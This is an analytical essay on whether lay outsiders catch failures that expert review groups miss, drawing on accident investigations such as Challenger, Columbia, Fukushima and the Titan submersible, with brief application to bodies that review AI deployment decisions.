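# Do naive outsiders' questions catch failures that expert groups miss?

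## What an outsider is and what counts as catching a failure

Organisations that make risky decisions usually ask an expert group, meaning people with specialist knowledge of the subject, to assess a plan before anyone carries it out. Expert groups still sometimes approve plans with fatal flaws. A common remedy is to bring in an outsider to ask the simple questions that specialists have stopped asking. But "outsider" can mean several different kinds of people, and "catching a failure" is also imprecise.

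Queen Elizabeth II asked a famous simple question of this sort on 5 November 2008, weeks after the September financial crash. She was opening a new building at the London School of Economics, where the economist Luis Garicano showed her a display about the credit crunch. According to Hodgson (2009), in *Letter to the Queen*, she asked, "Why did nobody notice it?" No television camera recorded the exchange, as Rajaraman points out in *Queen Elizabeth's finest hour*, so other versions exist.

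The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, gathered 33 economists, officials, journalists and politicians in June 2009 to work out an answer. In *The Global Financial Crisis*, Besley and Hennessy (2009) told the Queen that many people had foreseen the crisis, though nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank of England had issued warnings, and one large bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers. But most risk calculations covered only slices of financial activity, and the specialists lost sight of the system as a whole. Besley and Hennessy attributed this mainly to "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

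The Queen's question was a good one, but it caught nothing because she asked it after the crash, when everybody knew that there had been something to notice. The Irish Times' *Queen seeks answers for banking crisis* reports that in 2012, on a visit to the Bank of England, she suggested that people had got "lax" and that the regulator had no "teeth". These were sensible guesses, close to what the experts had by then written to her about hubris and light-touch regulation, but they also came after the crash.

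Strictly, someone catches a failure when they point out a real flaw before it does harm and the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The better candidates in this story are Raghuram Rajan, who warned a meeting of central bankers in 2005, and Nouriel Roubini, who warned a seminar at the International Monetary Fund in 2006. Both were professional economists, and their audiences heckled them. Rajaraman counts no other public warnings and thinks the claim that "many people" foresaw the crisis is plainly wrong. *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning* (Besley and Hennessy, 2010), a second letter to the Queen, cites others, including a 2003 analysis by Ministry of Defence staff of how economic shocks might spread between countries. Much of the disagreement is about how specific a warning has to be. A regulator can do little with a statement that trouble in one part of the world economy will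 affect the rest.

The second letter ended with a proposal that would have had the Queen ask about risks before a crisis instead of after it. Besley and Hennessy suggested that if she asked for a monthly summary of economic and financial risks, officials could hardly refuse. Nobody at the Academy's forum had volunteered to compile one.

Ten economists thought the Academy had been too lenient with their profession. In a rival letter drafted by Hodgson, they blamed a narrow training in mathematical technique that typically left out psychology, philosophy and economic history. They described themselves as a minority who had warned of this before, though the crash does not prove them right. If they were right, another hundred economists from the same departments would have helped very little.

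A body that reviews AI deployment decisions could have the same problem. Such a body decides whether an organisation may release an AI model or system, or widen its use, and on what conditions, including who gets access, what evidence of safety is enough and what would justify withdrawing it. Its members may have taken similar degrees, worked for the same few companies and read the same test results. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described how this kind of closeness hides errors in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). It was looking at independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks the software. If the checkers borrow the developers' test tools, a fault in the tools can hide a fault in the software from both teams. Checkers who work for the developers' company also share its culture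 and tend to overlook the same things. An AI review body that relies on the developer's own evaluations runs the same risk as checkers who borrow the developers' tools.

### Four kinds of distance

Adding an outsider to correct an expert group's shared blind spots makes sense only if the outsider differs from the group in the respect that matters. A person can differ from the group in knowledge, familiarity with the case, social membership or stake in the outcome.

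A homeowner who looks at an architect's drawing of her new kitchen and asks where the bins will go is a lay person, because she lacks specialist knowledge. But she knows the house better than the architect does and will have to live with the result, so she is not an outsider in familiarity or stake.

Being unfamiliar with a particular case is different from lacking expertise. A colleague reading a job application for the first time may have written dozens of them, yet still notice that it names the wrong company, a mistake the applicant has read past six times. The colleague catches it because this application is new to them.

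Someone can lack full social membership in a group and still know it well. A man who married into a family ten years ago knows how badly his wife's grandfather drives, and he may be the one who says so at dinner because he did not grow up with the rule that nobody mentions it. Independence requires having no stake in the outcome and not depending on anyone who does. A mechanic who inspects a used car for a buyer, at the same fee whatever she finds, has no stake in the sale. But if half her work comes from the seller, she is not independent, however much she knows about cars.

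The Queen was a mixed case. She was not an economist, but she had a financial stake. Hello!'s *Queen asks the crunch question* (2008) mentions that her investments had fallen in line with the London market's 25 per cent loss.

Software checkers divide independence in a similar way. The National Research Council considers them technically independent if they took no part in the development and form their own view of the problem. They are managerially independent if they answer to an organisation outside the programme and choose for themselves what to test, and financially independent if somebody outside the programme controls their budget. A team can have one kind of independence without another. For example, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money for this work from the programme.

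The council equates technical independence with a "fresh viewpoint", but its list does not include ignorance. It wants checkers who know the system or have the engineering background to learn it quickly. One participant in the British Academy's second forum had a similar kind of distance in mind, suggesting that nobody should hold a particular position of responsibility for more than eight years, which would replace one expert with another who was new to the job.

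Distance also has a disadvantage. The US Air Force told the council that the further a checking team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach them.

### Catches, false alarms and the person who questions everything

Whatever kind of outsider an organisation chooses, a concern can turn out in only a few ways.

| | The plan has the flaw | The plan does not have the flaw |
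|---|---|---|
| **Someone raises a concern before the harm** | Catch, if the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed | False alarm |
| **Nobody raises a concern** | Miss | Rightly left alone |

A false alarm is a concern that proves unfounded when checked. Yield is the share of raised concerns that prove right, so a reviewer who raises twenty concerns, three of them right, has a yield of 15 per cent. Marginal catch is the number of flaws one added reviewer finds that the existing group would have missed. If the group would have found two of those three flaws anyway, the reviewer's marginal catch is one.

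Marginal catch is what an organisation hopes to gain by adding a seat, and it is the hardest of these to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Air Force told the National Research Council that its independent checkers had found errors that everyone else would have missed. NASA makes a similar case for its own checking programme, which found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, after the agency's best engineers had worked on them. The NASA evidence is stronger because earlier reviewers had already missed the problems. But both organisations were vouching for their own practices, and the people who found the errors were specialists in both cases.

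A measure of how well outsiders catch failures should count false alarms as well as catches. A committee member who objected to every item in every plan would catch every flaw, because each flaw sits in some item, but would also object to everything sound. The share of objections that were correct would equal the share of items that were flawed, which is what picking items at random would give on average. The experts would still have to check the whole plan, as they would without this member. In practice the result would be worse, because checking takes time and people stop listening after many groundless objections. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, scores catches and false alarms together.

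Sorting real cases into the table can take decades. In 1978 a student telephoned William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the new 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan, to ask about its four main columns, which stand at the middle of the sides instead of at the corners. According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), LeMessurier then recalculated the diagonal braces for winds that strike a corner of the building and found 40 per cent more strain in half of them. His New York office had accepted bolts instead of welds at the joints, where the load increased by 160 per cent. He calculated that if a power failure stopped the machine that damps the tower's sway, a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would come about once in sixteen years. Welders secretly reinforced the joints at night, and the story became a staple of engineering ethics courses.

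It may have been a false alarm. In *Blown Away*, Dat Duthinh of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes how engineers there recalculated the wind loads with modern methods. They found that if the designers had made the tower safe against head-on winds, it was also safe against corner winds, whether bolted or welded. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh traces the scare to a shortcut. LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two full head-on winds pushing at the same moment, but the two loads do not peak together.

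The recalculation has its own gaps. The NIST engineers used wind-tunnel data from a building of similar proportions, and left out the neighbouring buildings and the tower's wedge-shaped top. But the original tests from the 1970s, which did include the neighbours, point the same way. The "if" also matters, because LeMessurier had found that his team left out a standard safety factor when sizing the bolts. *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*, a 2025 CNN report by Holland, still presents the danger as real. The recalculation looks more convincing to me, but nobody has settled which cell the student's question belongs in.

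### Three claims about lay people

Even if the danger was real, the Citicorp story supports a weaker conclusion than people draw from it. The claim that lay people catch failures can mean that they spot flaws themselves, that their questions lead experts to spot them, or that their presence changes how experts behave.

Diane Hartley came nearest to spotting the flaw unaided. She was an engineering student at Princeton, writing her undergraduate thesis with drawings and figures from LeMessurier's firm, and she calculated that corner winds put 42 per cent more stress on the tower than head-on winds did. Holland reports that she rang the firm and a project engineer convinced her that she had made a mistake. She put the conversation in a footnote and handed the thesis in. She had fresh eyes but also a fair amount of knowledge, so her case is weak evidence for what a lay person can do.

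Lee DeCarolis was much closer to a lay person. He was a first-year architecture student in New Jersey and believes he was the caller LeMessurier remembered. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis says that he passed on his professor's opinion that the columns were in the wrong place, and that he himself knew nothing about corner winds or bolts. LeMessurier defended the columns, then went on to check the braces because he thought the subject would interest his Harvard students. If the call prompted the recheck, the question was about the wrong part of the building, but it went to an expert who was willing to ring back and keep thinking. It is not certain that the call did prompt it, because LeMessurier's recollections were inconsistent, and ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a trade magazine's review of a recent book on the case, credits Hartley's queries,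 although she never spoke to LeMessurier.

The evidence on the effect of mere presence comes from software. The Air Force told the National Research Council that having a capable checking team gives developers a strong incentive to work carefully, even before the team has found anything. Developers may do this because they expect a competent reader, so a reader who could not follow the code might have no such effect. An expert who has to explain a decision to a lay person in plain words may also notice a gap while preparing the explanation. That is a separate mechanism, and the Air Force's experience is not evidence about it.

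The three claims need different tests. If lay people spot flaws themselves, their concerns should prove right often enough to justify checking them. If their questions prompt experts to find flaws, a study should record what the experts found on looking again rather than how often the concerns were right, since even a mistaken question can lead an expert to a real flaw. If a lay reviewer's presence prompts developers to fix flaws before the meeting, a good reviewer may have no catches to show. Only a comparison with similar plans that went through without the reviewer would show that effect.

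## Finding out why the experts missed it: what accident investigations show

An organisation that adds an outsider to its reviews is guessing at why earlier reviews failed. Expert groups miss flaws in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. If nobody in the group saw the flaw, someone who looks at the plan differently may see it. If an engineer saw it but could not get a decision-maker to act, another reviewer adds little, and the engineer needs a route to someone who can stop the plan. If the whole group saw it long ago and got used to it, someone has to compare the plan with the group's original standard.

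Accident investigators are well placed to find out which of these happened, because they can question witnesses and read what people wrote at the time. In the most famous cases, they found that somebody had known about the problem beforehand.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the events of the day before, starting when Lawrence Wear, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, asked a man from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, whether the company had any concerns about the cold forecast for the launch. The question was simple, but Wear was an insider,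 and he also asked what Thiokol had said about cold after a launch in January 1985.

The question went to Thiokol's engineers in Utah. That evening they recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. Roger Boisjoly, a member of the company's seal task force, explained by telephone that cold rubber hardens and might seal the joint too slowly. NASA's managers asked him to quantify the danger, but he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

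George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the rocket casings, sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot that had blown past the seals. Then a senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

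Lund later told the commission that the burden of proof had switched without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the booster was ready, but that night its engineers were trying to prove that it would fail. They could not, because every earlier booster had worked. All four senior officials the commission asked, including the launch director, said they had never heard of the objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, thought the matter belonged at his level and had been resolved there.

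More people asking questions would probably not have helped. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, said that he might be naive about launch rules, but he understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. He asked how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald objected, with good reason, that such a large mass of propellant insulates itself and would still be within the limit after several hours at 100 below zero. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his worries as advice.

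The Rogers Commission also found that, before the unheard warning, NASA and Thiokol managers had first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. After serious damage to a seal in 1985, the booster project placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived six times in a row. NASA also required every project to log anomalies after each flight, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the log that should have alerted senior managers had no entries about it.

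The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), named this process the normalisation of deviance. A group notices a departure from its own standard, nothing terrible follows, and the group comes to regard the departure as normal. It then judges the next, slightly larger departure against the new normal. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer, but Vaughan thought they had largely kept to the rules, which by 1986 allowed damaged seals. The testimony partly supports both accounts. The commission's account suggests protecting engineers from commercial pressure. On Vaughan's account, honest managers under no pressure might have launched too, so the organisation needed someone who had not lived through the gradual change, or at least a list of every waiver in front of the person who gave final approval.

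People who recommend outsiders often cite the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission who had never worked on rockets. At a televised hearing in February 1986 he squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, dipped it in iced water and showed that the rubber did not spring back. But Feynman had help from Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the commission, who had told him about working on his car's carburettor and wondering what cold does to rubber seals. Kutyna said many years later that the carburettor was a cover story to protect the astronaut Sally Ride, another commissioner, and her source. He said Ride had handed him a NASA document showing how O-rings stiffen in the cold.

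Knowledge of the flaw passed from NASA staff to Ride, then to Kutyna, then to Feynman, and Boisjoly had already presented it to NASA's managers the night before the launch. Because Feynman was famous and did not depend on NASA for his job, he was able to explain the flaw in a way that no one could suppress. That is a useful role for an independent outsider, but he did not discover the flaw, and he explained it only after seven people had died.

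NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven people on board. The history of the foam problem was much like that of the O-rings. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, design engineers considered foam loss dangerous early in the programme because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On later flights, shuttles repeatedly lost foam and still landed.

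This time, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* records, photographic analysts noticed the strike on film the morning after launch. Four days into the mission, Rodney Rocha, the chief engineer of the shuttle's structural engineering division at Johnson Space Center, sent an e-mail asking whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, but nobody answered. The board's report has a 34-page section on decisions like this and, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, lists eight missed opportunities.

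Engineers also asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit but never got them. Furniss reported for Flightglobal that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting the National Imagery and Mapping Agency's offer of images. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests. She told reporters she had heard that someone wanted images and had spent much of 22 January trying to find out who. According to The New York Times (2003), she asked at the Mission Evaluation Room, where Rocha was working. He did not speak up at her team's meeting either, and later said he regretted it.

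Here a manager was looking for the engineer with the concern while that engineer was looking for a manager to grant his request. An outsider in the meeting might have asked whether anybody in the building wanted pictures, but Ham had already asked that. It would have been more useful to require a named person to grant or refuse, in writing, any engineer's request for safety data.

Before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its final report, its chairman said nobody knew whether images of the damage would have changed the outcome. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if managers had understood the damage early enough. It also found that NASA had not learned the lesson of the 1986 Challenger accident. The board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but found managers and engineers who were overconfident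 and often bureaucratic.

### Fukushima and the Titan submersible

Decision-makers also reject warnings that they have clearly heard. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the safety systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. The regulator had earlier held expert meetings on whether the country's plants could survive a large natural disaster. At one in June 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, asked why the review had left out new evidence about the Jogan tsunami, which struck the north-east coast in the ninth century. "I find it unacceptable," he said, according to the AP (2012).

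The expert group lacked Okamura's kind of knowledge. *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (Hot Air, 2011) quotes a report that none of the seven panel members assigned to Daiichi was a tsunami expert, though they had met 22 times. The SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, adds in its summary of the same reporting that a TEPCO executive rebuffed Okamura because the company and the government thought earthquakes were the greater threat. The regulator then declared the plant safe.

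TEPCO's own preliminary simulations in 2008 suggested that the company had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that TEPCO did not follow these up and reported them to the regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The official who called the 7 March meeting remembered it as perfunctory, lasting 30 or 40 minutes (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). On 3 March, staff from TEPCO and two other utilities had asked a government committee to soften a draft warning about another Jogan-sized wave, and the committee's report used weaker wording, according to The Japan Times' *Tsunami alert softened days before 3/11* (2012).

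Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the causes "all foreseeable", as quoted in Facts and Details' *Japanese Government's Handling of the Tsunami and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, but the evidence in 2009 was less clear. A timeline from Nuclear Engineering International shows that TEPCO surveyed the coast for tsunami sediment after Okamura's intervention, and that the resulting paper, in January 2011, found none from the Jogan wave in the south of Fukushima prefecture. TEPCO also raised its tsunami defences to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres, but the wave that came was more than twice as high. TEPCO could reasonably have wanted more research before building a large sea wall, but it could have protected its backup power and cooling in the meantime. European operators had strengthened their plants after a flood at Blayais in France in 1999, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the Japanese operators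 knew about it.

According to the International House of Japan (2026), an American nuclear industry body recommended in a report a "questioning attitude" as the remedy, and thought it might have helped TEPCO deal with the tsunami. It might have, but Okamura had that attitude and was brushed off. The regulator could approve the plant without anyone answering his question. He also needed specialist knowledge of the Jogan wave to notice that it was missing. A lay person could have asked about the biggest wave ever to hit that coast, but whether that would have worked depends on who answered.

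OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, responded more harshly to a warning. Its submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) attributes the loss to the company's failure to follow established engineering practice for a carbon-fibre hull. The NTSB (2025), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also found that OceanGate had misread its own data on the hull's condition.

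David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, inspected Titan before its first planned season. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and at a two-hour meeting the next day he argued for more testing of the hull. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, fired him four days after the meeting. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes a transcript in which Rush told Lochridge that signing off the design was not everybody's job, just as it was not at Boeing.

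Lochridge then complained to the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, in February, and OceanGate sued him in June. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never began the investigation. An e-mail to the Coast Guard about the case was addressed to someone who no longer had that duty, and digital forensics later found that it had never arrived. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December. The Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity, and says that earlier intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic plans.

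Outside experts were also worried. In March 2018, more than twenty submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry practice. The Marine Technology Society decided that sending it would fall outside its by-laws, but a draft reached Rush anyway. He called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain.

In April 2019 another experienced submersible owner rode in Titan and heard sharp cracks like gunshots from one part of the hull. Afterwards he e-mailed Rush to ask how many more dives he planned and what his criteria for stopping were. People hope an outsider will ask plain questions like these. Rush answered that he planned up to five more dives and gave no criteria. The following month, a pilot with a flashlight found a crack in the hull.

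These early warnings concerned Titan's first hull, which OceanGate eventually scrapped and replaced with the one that imploded. But the company repeated the practice the critics had objected to, and tested the new hull on only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to about 3,800 metres.

Lay people did notice something wrong with the second hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as Titan neared the surface after a dive. A contractor reported this and other safety concerns to an OceanGate director, who told her that she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended. The passengers needed no training to hear the bang, and an engineer could have checked it against the hull sensor readings, which the Coast Guard concluded pointed to a significant structural failure.

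OceanGate's board also included an outsider, a retired Coast Guard admiral who told investigators that he had no background in marine safety when he joined. The investigators thought the board served mainly to lend the company credibility. Rush was chief executive and main pilot, and several employees considered him the safety officer too, so a critic inside the company had nobody else to appeal to. Someone in Lochridge's position needs a reviewer who does not report to the chief executive and can refuse permission to dive.

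### Hubble and Citicorp

Flaws that nobody noticed are less common in the well-known cases, and the Hubble Space Telescope is only a partial example. After NASA launched it in 1990, its pictures were blurred. The main mirror was too flat near its outer edge, by ten times the permitted error according to NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw*. The contractors had polished it almost perfectly to the wrong shape.

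The opticians had checked the Hubble telescope's mirror with a null corrector, an optical device that gives a simple, regular pattern when a curved mirror has the intended shape. Rodney, in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, traces the mirror's error to the assembly of one of three such devices. Each test with that device led the opticians to keep shaping the mirror incorrectly. The other two devices gave different results. Sologic, a company that teaches root-cause analysis, says that both were less accurate but detected the error because it was so large, and that the team discounted them in favour of the device it regarded as certified. It adds that quality staff could not enter the test laboratory and reported to the project's own managers.

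So the evidence was there, but apparently nobody concluded that the mirror was wrong. A lay visitor who knew about the three results could have asked why they disagreed. But the visitor would first have needed access to the team, which had an answer ready: it trusted its best instrument. An optical expert from another company would have been more likely to reject that answer. The inquiry board that found the fault included a professor of astronomy and the head of NASA's optics branch at Goddard, according to the title pages of NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990). The board found it in a few months, but it already knew from the pictures that there was an error to find.

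At the Citicorp tower in New York, a question from someone with little standing may have exposed an unseen flaw. LeMessurier's team had a reason not to look for it. NIST explains that the city's 1970 building code only required engineers to consider winds that hit the tower's faces head-on. Morgenstern adds that engineers at the time did not think a modern skyscraper could realistically collapse, so they limited sway mainly for the tenants' comfort.

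Diane Hartley, the Princeton student who had calculated the corner-wind stresses herself, did not know her inquiry had led to anything until a BBC programme told the story years later, as 99% Invisible recounts. LeMessurier remembered telling a male student that the columns were ideally placed to resist corner winds, according to Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower*. Because both the caller's identity and the danger are in doubt, the case is too uncertain to base a policy on.

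### Airline crews

Beyond these individual cases, the US National Transportation Safety Board published a study in 1994 of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor a colleague or challenge an error. The captain was flying in more than four-fifths of the accidents, so the person who should have objected was usually the junior one.

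Most of these misses belong with the unheard warnings, though "unspoken" might be a better word. A first officer is a trained pilot who sits beside the captain and sees much the same instruments. Replacing the first officer with a lay person would have made things worse. Airlines responded to accidents like these by training junior pilots to speak up and captains to invite their concerns.

The board also found that, where records were available, 11 of 15 accidents (73 per cent) happened on a crew's first day together and 7 of 16 (44 per cent) on their first flight. If crews typically stayed together for three or four days, only about a quarter to a third of accidents would fall on the first day by chance. The samples are small, and first days may differ from later ones in other ways, but the pattern is evidence against the idea that newness always helps. Simulator studies of fixation suggest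 that newness can help, since a newcomer sometimes breaks a team's wrong diagnosis. But two strangers in a cockpit also have to learn each other's working habits and whether it is safe to contradict each other.

### Who raised the flaw

The table sorts the cases by the kind of miss and by what the person who raised the flaw knew. Some accidents appear more than once because different things went wrong at different stages.

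| | Specialist in the matter | Some relevant training | Lay person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unseen flaw** | Hubble (contrary test results, but nobody drew the conclusion) | Citicorp: Hartley (possibly a false alarm) | Citicorp: DeCarolis (asked about the wrong part) |
| **Unheard warning: it never reached the person who could stop the plan** | Challenger: Boisjoly and Thompson; Columbia: Rocha; most of the airline crews | | |
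| **Unheard warning: it reached that person, who rejected it** | Fukushima: Okamura; Titan: Lochridge and the letter's signatories | Titan: the contractor | Titan: the passengers who heard the bang |
| **Accepted flaw** | Challenger: O-ring damage; Columbia: foam loss | | |

The passengers' entry is a guess about how far their report travelled, because the Coast Guard says the contractor told a director but doesn't say whether Rush heard it from her. The lay column has only two entries, and neither is a clear catch. The people who came closest to preventing these accidents were specialists who had bad news but no power. An organisation that reads these reports should find out what its own specialists have been saying before it recruits people who know less.

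None of these groups had a lay person whose job was to ask questions before the decision, unless the admiral counts. So although the near-empty column shows that the absence of lay people was not the obvious problem, it cannot show that they would have failed.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Even the finding that experts had warned of the disaster is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators start with cases that ended in disaster. Suppose that engineers object before 30 of 100 launches and that two launches end in disaster, both after an objection. An investigator would find an ignored warning behind every disaster. But a manager who cancelled after every objection would have cancelled 30 launches, and only two of those cancellations, about 7 per cent, would have prevented a disaster. These numbers are invented, and accident reports do not give the real ones.

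Hardy told the commission that the argument over the O-rings was not unlike the discussions on many earlier launches. If he was right, the managers on the telephone that night heard something familiar, and most of the earlier arguments had ended in safe flights. He had every reason to describe the evening as ordinary, but his description may still be accurate.

Even if few objections turned out to be right, that alone would not justify ignoring them, because a group can accept many false alarms if each one delays it by only half a day. In the afternoon, Thiokol advised waiting until noon or later the next day, which would have caused very little disruption. By the evening, the engineers were proposing a minimum temperature of 53°F, and Mulloy complained that NASA might then be unable to launch until April. Much of the disagreement was about whether the engineers were asking for a delay or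 a new rule.

Hindsight adds a second distortion. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than other people do, and are largely unaware that the knowledge has influenced them. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, more or less admitted this when he told the commission that he would have had a different attitude with the advantage of that week's testimony. The evidence available on the night of the call was mixed. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly could only reply that the cold launch had produced much more.

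The Challenger engineers had better evidence than they used. They based their case against launching on flights with damaged seals, and among those the link with temperature looked weak. The commission later added the flights with no damage and found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. The engineers had studied the failures and left out the successes, the same mistake that readers of accident reports make. A statistician with no knowledge of rockets might well have asked for the missing flights.

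People in large organisations also have so many worries that investigators looking for a particular one will usually find it. If a seal cracks, they will probably find an e-mail about seals among those of thousands of engineers, but they have no reason to collect the equally anxious e-mails about valves that worked. Accident reports therefore probably overstate the share of failures in which a warning was ignored, compared with those nobody foresaw. The choice of famous cases adds to this bias, because ignored engineers make better stories than faults nobody thought of.

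The Titan evidence is stronger than most. Lochridge wrote down his list and Rush recorded the meeting more than five years before the implosion, and people outside the company made similar criticisms at about the same time, so the criticisms didn't depend on hindsight. The first hull then cracked. The critics also objected to skipped tests, which OceanGate could have run to learn whether they were right, whereas being certain about Okamura's warning meant waiting for more research or for the tsunami.

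Warnings that people act on are the hardest to judge. LeMessurier's tower stayed up after the welders' work, but it might have stood without it. There was no accident to investigate, and the public heard nothing until 1995. Engineers could reassess the danger only because they had measurements they could use to recalculate it.

An organisation can avoid some of these problems with its own decisions by keeping records before anything goes wrong. It can write down each objection before the outcome is known, along with who raised it, what answer they got and whether they accepted that answer, and it can keep the objection on file even if no failure follows. It can also list every waiver next to the original limit. An AI review body, for example, would record each time a developer missed one of its own safety thresholds and went ahead anyway. After a few dozen decisions, these records would show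 whether the problems the body missed were mostly unseen, unheard or accepted, and so whether it needed a lay person, a better reporting line or a firmer rule.

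## Choosing the outsider: ignorance, fresh eyes, social distance and independence

An organisation whose records show flaws that its expert group missed has a reason to add an outsider, but it must still decide how that person should differ from the group. An outsider may lack specialist knowledge, be new to the case, belong to none of the group's circles, or have no stake in the outcome. Someone who differs in all four ways will also need the most help to follow the plan. Researchers have mostly studied these differences one at a time, and some turn out to be much more useful than others.

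### Fresh eyes

Someone new to the case helps most when a team has settled on a wrong explanation. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators thought it had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About two hours later Brian Mehler, a supervisor arriving for the next shift, suspected the valve and had the operators close another valve behind it, but by then it was too late to save the core.

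Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, count Three Mile Island among the accidents in which the crew seems to have fixated, holding to a first diagnosis despite evidence against it. The first diagnosis is usually reasonable given what the team knows at the time, but it then affects how the team interprets everything that follows. Some problems make fixation more likely because their early signs strongly suggest a plausible wrong answer, and only later, weaker signs suggest the right one. A newcomer who sees all the signs together has no earlier diagnosis to defend.

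In 1984 the psychologist David Woods analysed how 23 experienced nuclear power crews handled 99 simulated emergencies. He separated errors of execution, in which operators had the right plan but did the wrong thing, from errors of diagnosis, in which they misjudged the state of the plant. According to James Reason's *Human Error* (1990), the crews noticed about half of their execution errors, but operators noticed their diagnostic errors only when somebody with fresh eyes pointed them out.

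Woods's later summaries are slightly weaker. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by Woods, Cook and two colleagues, describes a 1987 review in which Woods and others combined several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. They found that corrections of this kind came "primarily" from other crew members with a fresh point of view. Woods and Cook also wrote that it "usually" takes such a person. In both summaries, the people with fresh eyes were mostly other members of the crew, who could read the instruments. The evidence supports bringing in another operator, but it does not cover lay people.

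Outside control rooms, too, people catch wrong actions more often than wrong beliefs. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes an experiment by Carl Martin Allwood in which sixteen people thought aloud while solving statistics problems. They caught 87 per cent of their execution errors but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method. In the aviation incident reports that Alexander studied, pilots reported few slips of the hand, probably because they correct most of these before anything worth reporting happens. Forgotten steps and mistaken intentions were mostly discovered when air traffic control intervened. Controllers are specialists too, but they watch the flight from somewhere else and know what they cleared it to do.

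Someone with fresh eyes needs something to compare the work with. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. The nurses worked from medication cards, which nobody compared with the doctors' original orders. The researchers estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, and staff filed 36 reports.

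*Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a trainee surgeon who was preparing to remove a tumour from the left side of a patient's head, but had positioned the patient for an operation on the right. The consultant in charge came in to check the positioning, missed the mistake and left. The trainee, the anaesthetist and the nurse then carried out a formal check and agreed that the operation was on the left and, wrongly, that they had prepared the left side. After the trainee had made the incision, but before anyone had opened the skull, the consultant returned, looked at the scans and stopped the operation. He had the same expertise on both visits and was hardly new to the case on the second, but this time he looked at the scans instead of the patient's position on the table.

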